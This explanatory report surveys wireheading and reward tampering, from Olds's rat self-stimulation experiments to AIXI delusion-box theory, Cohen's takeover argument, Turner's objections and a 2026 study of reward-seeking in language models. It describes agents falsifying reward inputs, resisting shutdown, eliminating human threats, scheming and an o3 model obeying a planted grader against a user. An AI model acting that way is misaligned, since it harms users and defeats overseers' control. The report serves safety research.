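# Wireheading and reward tampering: can machines be made to pursue what is valued rather than the reward signal?

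## What are wireheading and reward tampering?

Wireheading is triggering a reward or pleasure signal directly, instead of doing whatever normally brings it about. The word comes from science fiction, and the idea from experiments on rats in the 1950s. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed the word for a problem with systems trained or built to maximize a numerical score. Such a system may be able to raise the score without doing its job, for instance by altering the program that computes the score or the information that program receives. This is more precisely called reward tampering. Wireheading is also relevant to an old dispute in ethics over whether a person who felt constant pleasure, from whatever source, would be living well.

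### The rats and the word

The discovery began when James Olds, a psychologist in Montreal with little experience of brain surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and accidentally placed it well forward of the target (Norgren 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). Olds set the rat on a table top and used a hand-held button to send brief pulses of current through the electrode. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), the rat kept returning to the place where it had last been shocked. When Olds switched on the current while the rat was in a different spot, it came to prefer that spot instead.

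Olds and Peter Milner, then a graduate student, repeated the test in a box with a lever and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954). NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. For three hours, each press of the lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for another half-hour the lever did nothing. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. When the electrode was in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, rats pressed persistently with the current as their only reward. Olds and Milner called the current's control over the animals extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation". At some other sites the animals did all they could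 to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) later measured the effect. A rat that received no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box. A rewarding current raised the rate to 200 or more an hour, and to as many as 7,000 at the most effective sites. Olds also made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks for the brain current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal. This behaviour shows that the rats wanted the current, but it doesn't prove that they liked it.

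In popular retellings, the rats kept pressing until they starved. Larry Niven used that version in the science fiction that gave wireheading its name. In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* and related stories, a "wirehead" is a person with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre, and wireheads usually die because they neglect everything else. The technical paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) repeats a milder version, in which the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

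The experimental record is more mixed. The 1954 test periods lasted three hours, too short for a rat to starve. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in its hypothalamus, pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept and resumed at the same rate when it woke. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, the site that made the 1954 paper famous, slowed down when they had the pedal all day. One of them pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for only an hour, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it could press at will.

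The starvation goes back to a different experiment, by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Hungry rats had to choose between food and current, and some chose current to the point of starving. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, point out that this work relied on a complicated schedule of food deprivation, and that later experiments got similar results with running wheels instead of brain current. So the feeding schedule probably did part of the damage. Furlanetti and colleagues also ran current continuously for three to six weeks through the brains of twelve rats that had unlimited food. The rats lost 4 to 6 per cent of their weight, then regained it with the current still on. This is weaker evidence than the refutation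 the experimenters take it to be, because they controlled the current themselves and the rats never had to leave a lever to eat. The earlier work still supports the narrower claim that a rat that can feed only at set times may give up food for the current.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, puts a computer program in the rat's place. The program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards. At each step, the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. The agent also receives a number called the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule, in practice usually another computer program, that calculates this number from information about the state. A *policy* specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The standard aim is to find the policy that earns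 the largest total reward, on average, over all the steps.

Everitt and colleagues, then at DeepMind and the Australian National University, illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds around. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1. Because the agent receives this reward at every step, a diamond adds more to the total the earlier it arrives. The best policy is therefore to bring the diamonds in quickly and leave the rocks outside.

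During training, an agent tries out actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. After training, the policy can run without anyone computing a reward. In some systems, however, the agent keeps learning while it works, in the same world that contains the machinery that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse this "online" case, where tampering is easiest to see. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn from it in separate phases, but they do not work out the details.

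A *reward maximiser* is an agent that chooses its actions because it expects them to bring the most reward. Reward can shape an agent's policy without becoming the agent's aim, much as a dog that learned to sit for biscuits may still sit when none are offered. Researchers disagree about how often training produces reward maximisers.

### Observed and intended reward

Textbook treatments assume that the designer has assigned rewards so that an agent that collects the most reward has done the task. In a real system, a physical process produces the reward, using sensors, a program and often some way for people to correct the program. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives, from the *intended reward*, which it would receive if the process worked as its designers meant it to.

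In a second version of their grid, the observed reward can differ from the intended reward. The reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area times one parameter, plus the number of rocks there times another. The designers want these parameters to be +1 and −1, but each is a tile on the floor that flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. Another tile stands for the user, and stepping on it sets both parameters to their intended values. If the agent makes both parameters +1 and then pushes one diamond and one rock into the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the intended reward is 0.

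Stepping on a parameter tile counts as tampering, even though it is an ordinary move in the game, because the designers assumed the agent would keep off those tiles. They also assumed it would not walk around the user. Everitt and colleagues' definition specifies which parts of the world make up the reward function and what the designers assumed about them. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by making one of these assumptions fail. Whether an action is tampering therefore depends on what the designers intended, and can't be determined from a list of states, actions and rewards alone. Under this definition, an agent that avoids the user to escape a correction has also tampered, even if it touches nothing.

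### Four ways to get reward without doing the task

In the most familiar failure, the reward process is intact, but the designers have written a reward function that rewards the wrong thing, and the agent earns reward by doing it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) cites a boat-racing game in which the scoring worked exactly as written, but the program learned to circle one spot, repeatedly picking up a stray reward, and never reached the finishing line.

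An agent may instead change the reward function or overwrite its output. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A hypothetical agent that was capable enough could use this bug to set its own score.

Writing a good reward function by hand is difficult, so engineers often train one on human feedback, which gives an agent the chance to corrupt the feedback. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If they do, and if their task was to serve useful content, Everitt and colleagues count this as reward tampering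 by present-day systems.

The agent can also falsify the inputs to the reward function without changing the function or the feedback. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The designers chose a sensible thing to reward and the reward function works as written, but it receives a false position. Everitt and colleagues compare this to virtual reality, which people use partly to convince their own brains that they are somewhere more interesting. The extreme case is the "delusion box", a hypothetical device that gives an agent control over everything its reward function receives.

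### Where authors draw the lines

Few writers dispute that these things can happen, but they classify them differently. Everitt and colleagues restrict tampering to influence on the reward process and exclude "gaming" of a reward function, such as the boat's circling. They later blur this distinction somewhat by describing falsified inputs as a variety of gaming. They count inputs as falsified if the agent has changed the relation between its observations and the features that matter for the task beyond the range the designers allowed for. Turning its head is within that range, but holding a picture in front of the camera is tampering, even though the camera still accurately records what is in front of it.

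Majha and colleagues call all such cases wireheading and classify them by which of six parts the agent corrupts: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the mapping that produces observations from the state of the world, the agent's belief about that state, or the procedure that updates the belief. What an agent gains from each depends on the design. If reward is computed directly from the state, faking observations doesn't increase it. But if the reward function uses observations, a cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Closing its eyes no longer helps if designers score the robot's beliefs about dirt instead, but a robot that can edit its own memory could make itself believe the room is clean.

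Majha and colleagues conjecture that wireheading and exploiting a badly written reward function are the only two ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designers'. That looks too strong, because a trained system might end up with some aim other than reward. The conjecture could hold at most for agents that do pursue reward.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. It describes reward hacking as exploiting a reward function that measures what it was designed to measure but captures the real objective badly, and wireheading as interfering with the measurement. Read literally, these definitions make wireheading a separate category from reward hacking rather than a subset of it. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a badly chosen measure calls for a better one, while interference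 calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal.

Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, but by Everitt and colleagues' test it could count as input tampering, depending on how much variation in the camera's view the designers had meant to allow.

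| What the agent does | Everitt and colleagues | Majha and colleagues | Africa and Ting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a badly written reward function | Gaming, outside tampering | Specification gaming | Reward hacking |
| Changes the reward function or its output | Reward-function tampering, "sometimes called wireheading" | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Corrupts the feedback that trains the function | Reward-function tampering | Outside the taxonomy | No separate category |
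| Falsifies the function's inputs | Input tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading |

This report uses *reward hacking* as the broadest term, for any way of getting high reward without doing the intended task, including what the boat did. *Reward tampering* is a narrower term for when the agent influences the process that produces reward in ways its designers did not intend. It includes *reward-function tampering*, which is changing the function, its output or the feedback that trains it, and *input tampering*, which is feeding the function false information about the world. *Wireheading* keeps its older, looser meaning of getting the reward or pleasure signal directly, independently of what the signal should track, so it applies to rats and people as well as machines.

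### What to measure, and whether the measurement is safe

The dispute over terms rests on two questions that people often confuse: what the agent's score should measure, and whether the agent can corrupt the measurement. Protecting the boat game's scoring program from tampering would not stop the boat from circling, because the score rewards circling. In the car's case, arrival at the destination is a good thing to reward, but a bug in the receiver corrupts the measurement.

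Answering one question therefore doesn't answer the other. Majha and colleagues note that an agent may still be able to hijack its reward even when the reward function is perfectly specified. Everitt and colleagues propose designs that aim to remove the incentive to tamper, but they say these leave open how to specify a good reward function. The two questions are still connected in practice, because any real task of interest needs a complicated mechanism to judge whether the agent has done it, and that complexity gives the agent more places to interfere.

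They are hardest to tell apart when the thing to be measured is itself a feeling. Suppose a machine's score is the amount of pleasure people feel, and the machine fits everyone with electrodes like those in Olds's rats. The score may be entirely accurate, with no false input and no altered program. Whether anything has gone wrong then depends on what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing good for people has reason to call the result a success, but someone persuaded by Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a life of simulated experiences, will call it a disaster. Safeguards on the reward function cannot settle that disagreement.

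## Why would a reward maximiser take control of its own reward?

A reward maximiser compares its options only by how much reward it expects from each. If it can overwrite the reward, and expects more from overwriting than from doing the task, overwriting is the better choice by its own standard, even if nothing has malfunctioned. Theorists have tried to work out how confident of success such an agent must be before it tries to tamper, and how it would behave afterwards.

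### AIXI

Much of this work starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent reward maximiser that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The environment is unknown at the start, so AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and rules out those that contradict its experience so far. Simpler programs get more weight, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. AIXI then takes the action that leads to the highest weighted average reward across the remaining programs, assuming that it will choose its later actions in the same way. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to study what a reward maximiser would do with unlimited computing power.

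Even a reward maximiser like AIXI could overlook a way to tamper with its reward if its starting assumptions were unlucky. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small versions of AIXI and related agents, one of which made a similar mistake. It started out thinking it very likely that the squares next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points per step for ever. It would lose only 1 point per step by staying put, so it never moved and never found out that there were no traps.

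### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what an AIXI-like agent would do with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own inputs. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

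The agent does not know at first that the box exists, but exploring leads it to assign some probability, *P*, to the box's existence. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and *r* is the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone.

Suppose the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. The agent gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is at least *P*.

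If it behaves honestly, it gets *r* when the box exists and at most 1 when the box doesn't. Its expected reward is therefore at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which simplifies to 1 − *P*(1 − *r*).

The agent must prefer the box once the lower limit for using it exceeds the upper limit for honesty:

*P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time it is about 67 per cent sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the figure is about 91 per cent. An agent that earns more from honest work loses more if the attempt fails, so it needs to be more confident that the box exists.

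These figures are the latest points at which the agent switches, and it may switch much earlier. The derivation assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum. If the agent instead expects 0.5 from honest work in either kind of world, it switches once it thinks the box more likely than not to exist. If it loses no reward by failing, any chance that the box exists is enough. Raising the reward for honest work therefore gives limited protection, because the agent still has something to gain unless it already earns the maximum at every honest step.

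Aslanides built a working demonstration of the same idea. An agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile let the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward would read as the largest whole number the programming language could safely handle, about 10 to the power of 16. The agent could plan only six steps ahead, so it searched for the dispenser as intended until it came within six steps of the second tile, then went straight there. After that, every action brought the same reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

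The result follows from how Aslanides wrote the agent, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. But it does show how little an observer can learn from an agent's earlier good behaviour, since this agent would have appeared to be doing its job until the tile came within range.

### Is reward the problem?

To find out whether the problem was specific to reward, Ring and Orseau considered three other agents that planned in the same way but each had a different measure of success.

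One agent seeks a goal and succeeds when its observations match a description of that goal. Each step of delay halves the value of success. The agent programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that fits the description. If the fake sequence takes three steps and the real goal takes ten, the agent will use the box if it puts the probability that the box exists above 1 in 128.

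Another agent tries to predict its next input. It makes errors because the world is complicated, so it has the box replace its real input with a sequence that is easy to predict.

The last agent seeks knowledge. It tries to rule out as many of its candidate worlds as possible, so it looks for inputs it did not expect. The box is little use for this, because the agent wrote the program that produces the output. Watching that output can confirm that the box exists, but to learn anything more about the world behind it, the agent has to let real observations through.

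The box is thus a problem for any agent that can manufacture the inputs by which it measures success, and reward is just the simplest case. The reward learner needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still see the world, whereas the agents that seek goals or predictions have to blind themselves. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, and think the blinded agents resemble people more closely than the reward learner does. Bill Hibbard later proposed a different remedy, in which the agent's utility function refers to its model of the world instead of its observations.

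Ring and Orseau's conclusion that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence is hard to accept. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they only expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. The worlds their agent considers possible also contain no randomness. When Aslanides placed a source of random noise beside two knowledge-seekers drawn to unpredictable inputs, both stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. A third, which valued changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. But even a knowledge-seeker without this flaw has no particular reason to do what people want.

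### Why tampering leads to self-preservation

The agent in the maze could stop working after it reached the tile because nothing could switch it off, and nothing can switch off AIXI either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents "dualistic" if they exist outside their environment and exchange only actions and observations with it. A real machine runs on hardware that other things in the world can damage or reprogram. Theorists have since proposed versions of AIXI that are less detached from their environment. One of these, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains.

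Ring and Orseau dealt with the problem by placing the agent's code inside the environment, where the environment can read and overwrite it. They then compared the reward learner with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

The argument uses a simple case in which the agent's code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. While the original is running, it makes the box output 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also how the survival agent scores outcomes. Since both agents look equally far ahead, the same plan is best for both. Once the reward learner controls its reward, it only has to keep its code unchanged.

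A survival agent still needs to know what in the world might alter it. It may also become extremely cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. After enough experience the agent never tries that action again, even if it has become harmless. They suggest that an agent looking for a safe place to use its box might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate. People who can reprogram the agent would be among those threats.

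The equivalence holds only if the replacement program would be worse at collecting reward. If the replacement would also set the box to 1, the original would have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau first give the result for an agent that knows its environment, then say it is reasonable to assume that it also holds for one that is still learning. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and offer full proofs only where they can.

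### How an agent might discover that it can tamper

Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already learned about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have reason to look for one.

Michael Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box (a different device from the delusion box) whose screen always shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. This removes the problem of deciding what to reward. But the number still has to reach the agent, so someone points a camera at the screen, and software reads the image and passes the number on as reward.

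The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and two hypotheses fit its experience. Reward could equal the number on the screen, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, which is the proximal model. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data can't show which model is right.

The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The designers never meant the paper to count, but the agent can't learn this from anything it observes, because its only evidence about the goal comes through the camera. One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the designers could tell the agent that the paper doesn't count. Cohen replied that if they pressed a button to mark such rewards as wrong, the agent could adopt a slightly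 longer hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

In Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he defends the six assumptions on which the argument rests. In plain terms, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so weighs the costs and benefits of learning more.
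3. It does not start with a large bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models against each other at little cost.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four lead to the experiment with the paper. The last two concern what the agent does with the result, and they are why Cohen expects a catastrophe.

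### Why the agent would guard its reward against people

An agent in control of its reward could be dangerous because it would also have to stop people from interfering. The hosts of Hear This Idea asked why it wouldn't just change a line of its own code, or fix the value in the memory cell where the reward arrives. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. An agent that plans over a long period would then lose nearly all its possible reward.

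The agent also has no reason to stop at a reasonable level of security. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward at some point in the next million years. Any plan that cuts this to one in ten million is an improvement, even if it involves a worldwide defence against comets. The agent's calculation contains no term for waste, so it would not reject such a plan as wasteful, as a person might. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the conclusion, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

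One of the hosts wondered whether the proximal model mattered, since an agent with the distal model might also seize power to stop people interfering. Cohen agreed that it might, but thought the two cases were different. If the reward tracks how good the world is, an agent that protects it is protecting something good. If the reward is a person's report of being satisfied, an agent with the distal model has a reason for restraint, because the person would probably object to a takeover, while an agent with the proximal model needs only the report.

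### Objections to the assumptions

The best-known objection is that agents trained with reward don't pursue reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, so collecting a lot of reward is not enough to qualify. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also counts as an error the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning inherently tends towards wireheading. On this view, an agent may never consider where its reward comes from, because reward isn't its goal.

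Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what raises the score in each new game and then do that, which Cohen counts as deliberately pursuing reward. He concedes that an agent could excel at chess just by trying to win. His reply is convincing for tasks in which an agent has to learn its goal during the task. It is weaker for other tasks, where Cohen expects training to find the same strategy because it works there too. Turner and Cohen also have partly different systems in mind. Turner later limited his post to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world, whereas Cohen's agent plans with such a model. Whether training produces agents that pursue reward is partly an empirical question.

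Cohen himself helped design an exception to the assumption about rational planning, a pessimistic agent described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). In the paper's example, an operator types in the agent's rewards. An ordinary planner might seize the keyboard to find out whether reward depends on the typing or on the operator's approval, and then adjust its strategy. The pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. One of those models predicts that seizing the keyboard will displease the operator and earn little reward, so the agent never tries it.

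Developers may also break this assumption by accident. Chatbot makers often start with a model that imitates human text and use reinforcement learning to improve it, while keeping its behaviour close to the original model's. Cohen thinks this constraint could keep a system safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an AI that only imitates humans would threaten humanity with extinction. But Cohen expects the constraint to become less attractive once reinforcement learning generally outperforms people. A developer who wants superhuman results then has a reason to loosen it.

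The assumption that the agent has no strong bias against the proximal model fails in some settings. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess, so the program would not test the more complicated one. Cohen argues that agents that work in the real world lack this protection, since they have to understand cameras and computers anyway. He leaves open whether designers could make the proximal model complicated enough that even these agents would ignore it.

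Experiments are worth the reward they sacrifice only if the agent cares about the distant future. An agent that values just its next five rewards may lose more by testing than it could gain, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot learn anything from a test. Cohen regards short horizons as a real safeguard, but many people will want systems that plan for the long term. He also expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

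The assumption that a takeover is possible might be false if engineers could physically prevent one. Cohen has proposed sealing an AI in a room with its human operator and having it pursue only the reward it receives before the door opens. Tripwires would end the session if the seal were threatened. The AI might still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved reward, but it would gain no reward from events outside the room. The operator could still carry useful ideas out. Cohen doubts that many developers would take these precautions unless regulation required them.

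The remaining assumption is that the more capable side wins. The hosts of Hear This Idea pointed out that powerful groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked whether several equally capable AIs might restrain one another. Cohen replied that such AIs would do better by cooperating to secure all their rewards and leaving people out. This seems plausible if each can secure its own reward without taking much from the others, but he offers no formal model of the bargaining.

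Cohen allows some room for these objections. Using figures he describes as biased towards optimism, he gives only a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by incautious developers would violate at least one assumption. That number is his personal judgement and does not follow from the theory. He also limits the argument to agents capable of taking over the world, and says that human-level AI would not pose this threat directly. A weaker agent that planned well would expect people to shut it down if it did anything that looked bad, so it would have reason to behave. Its good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence against the theory.

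## Does training with rewards produce agents that want reward?

AIXI pursues reward because Hutter defined it that way. Most modern AI systems instead get whatever goals they have from training. The theory of delusion boxes and guarded cameras therefore applies to a trained system only if training on reward produces an agent that aims at reward. Turner argued in 2022 that it usually doesn't. In 2026 researchers found a way to measure something close to this aim in large language models.

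### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, making them more likely to run again in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens that processing. It strengthens a plan to get the button pressed only if such a plan was already helping to steer the robot.

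The robot may later learn how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, training would make it press again. But it decides using its current tendencies, which concern rubbish. Turner adds that a robot clever enough to foresee the effect would have a reason to avoid the button, because if it came to care only about the button, it would leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for a similar reason: they already care about other things, such as their dogs, and don't want to stop caring about them.

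Textbook theorems appear to contradict this, since they guarantee that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the guarantee depends on conditions that real agents don't meet. An agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so sensible agents don't explore that thoroughly and may never try tampering.

Others argue that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so for agents that want it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. Selection for reward also favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. This is a good argument against the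 claim that reward-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking or predict which aim training will produce.

Turner allows for exceptions. A robot that happened to hit the button early in training would learn to hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences. He also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires about reward. An agent might also seize the button without wanting reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, points out that an AI would probably want to control the button so that no one could use it to change the AI's values.

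### Agents that plan

Critics think Turner leaves out too much by restricting the argument to methods without a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The clearest case is a planner like AIXI. If its model of the world correctly predicts that seizing the button brings the most reward, it will choose that plan the first time it considers it, even with no experience of tampering.

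Turner accepts this for AIXI, but doubts that AIXI resembles anything people will train. He suggests that whether an agent optimizes reward depends on how much of its computation consists of searching through plans as it acts. He doesn't expect reward optimization from a program that searches ahead but uses a trained network to judge the positions it reaches. That seems right for such a program, because the search finds whatever the network rates highly, and the network may have learned to value good positions instead of the reward signal.

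Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, develops this point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His agent plans ahead using a learned model of the world, but it can't look up the reward for an imagined event and has to estimate it from past rewards. Byrnes compares the system to a planner with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the planner rates an event at 10 points and the actual reward is −5, the demon lowers the appeal of whatever the planner was thinking about. The demon stands for the learning algorithm and understands nothing about the world. Together, planner and demon tend to increase reward, but the planner pursues things such as food and friendship.

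The planner can also come to desire reward itself, if it is thinking about reward when some arrives. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting nothing else. He expects the weak kind and thinks nearly all people have something like it.

Two features of learning work against even the weak drive. First, credit may go mainly to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late to receive it. Second, credit is assigned only when a reward differs from the prediction, which leads to what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. By then the reward is already expected, so the desire stays attached to sweets.

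This protection lasts only until the agent tries wireheading. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that receives reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and will take control of the button if it can. It may not want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, but if it did so once, the reward would reinforce the behavior.

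The difference between the button and the wire may not matter much for safety. If the designers meant a person to press the button, an agent that seizes it has already tampered with its reward. Byrnes is pessimistic about such agents anyway, arguing in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that reward functions that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world lead to AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

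### Why reward-seeking fits the training data

Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts about reward early on, when the agent knows nothing about reward. But a language model first learns from a vast body of text that includes discussions of reinforcement learning, so thoughts about reward may already be present when training with rewards begins, and that training could strengthen them. Turner withdrew the argument in a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

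*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine what it learns. This supports Turner's view that reward alone doesn't determine what an agent will want. It also means that if a model already reasons about graders, training could make it do so more.

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to get a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. When the grader makes a mistake, the second model scores higher, so training favours it. Getting a high score is also a single goal that applies to coding, mathematics and conversation, so training can strengthen it in all of them.

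Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the same reasons apply to a family of related goals. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, describes several kinds of agent that could all do well in training:

- One kind seeks reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- Another seeks the *return* on its current action. This is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted: *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is usually below 1. If the only reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models, this agent behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode.
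- An influence-seeker wants to go on shaping how the AI behaves once developers deploy it, and will give up reward for this.
- A schemer wants influence in order to achieve some further goal, and collects reward only because this helps.

Redwood thinks training may favour the simpler goals over scheming. A schemer has to keep checking whether reward still serves its long-term goal. If it always does during training, the check is wasted effort, and training may remove it. Redwood doesn't claim that any of these agents is certain to appear. A mix of narrower motives could score just as well.

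### The Apollo and OpenAI study

A test can tell the two kinds of model apart only if the grader and the developers disagree, because otherwise the models behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created this disagreement by changing what models believed about their grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, collaborated on the study. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor watching a deployed system. The boat that circled for points was not reward-seeking under this definition, because it did not represent a grader.

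The simplest approach would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and sometimes this works. In an example from the companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test, and one sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so.

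Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model by training it further on thousands of fake documents they had generated, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described a world in which a grader preferred one style of code. They covered what the grader and others wanted but not how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't copy a behaviour from them.

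Early attempts with one preference at a time failed because a model that learned one party preferred a style often inferred that other parties did too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The researchers solved this by giving the grader and a rival party opposite preferences. They trained two copies of the same model, with the preferences swapped in the second copy.

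Let *f* be a feature of code, such as using double quotation marks instead of single ones. *G* is the grader, *D* is the rival party, and *R* is the share of a copy's answers that contain *f*. Then:

grader gap = *R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants the opposite) − *R*(*G* wants the opposite, *D* wants *f*)

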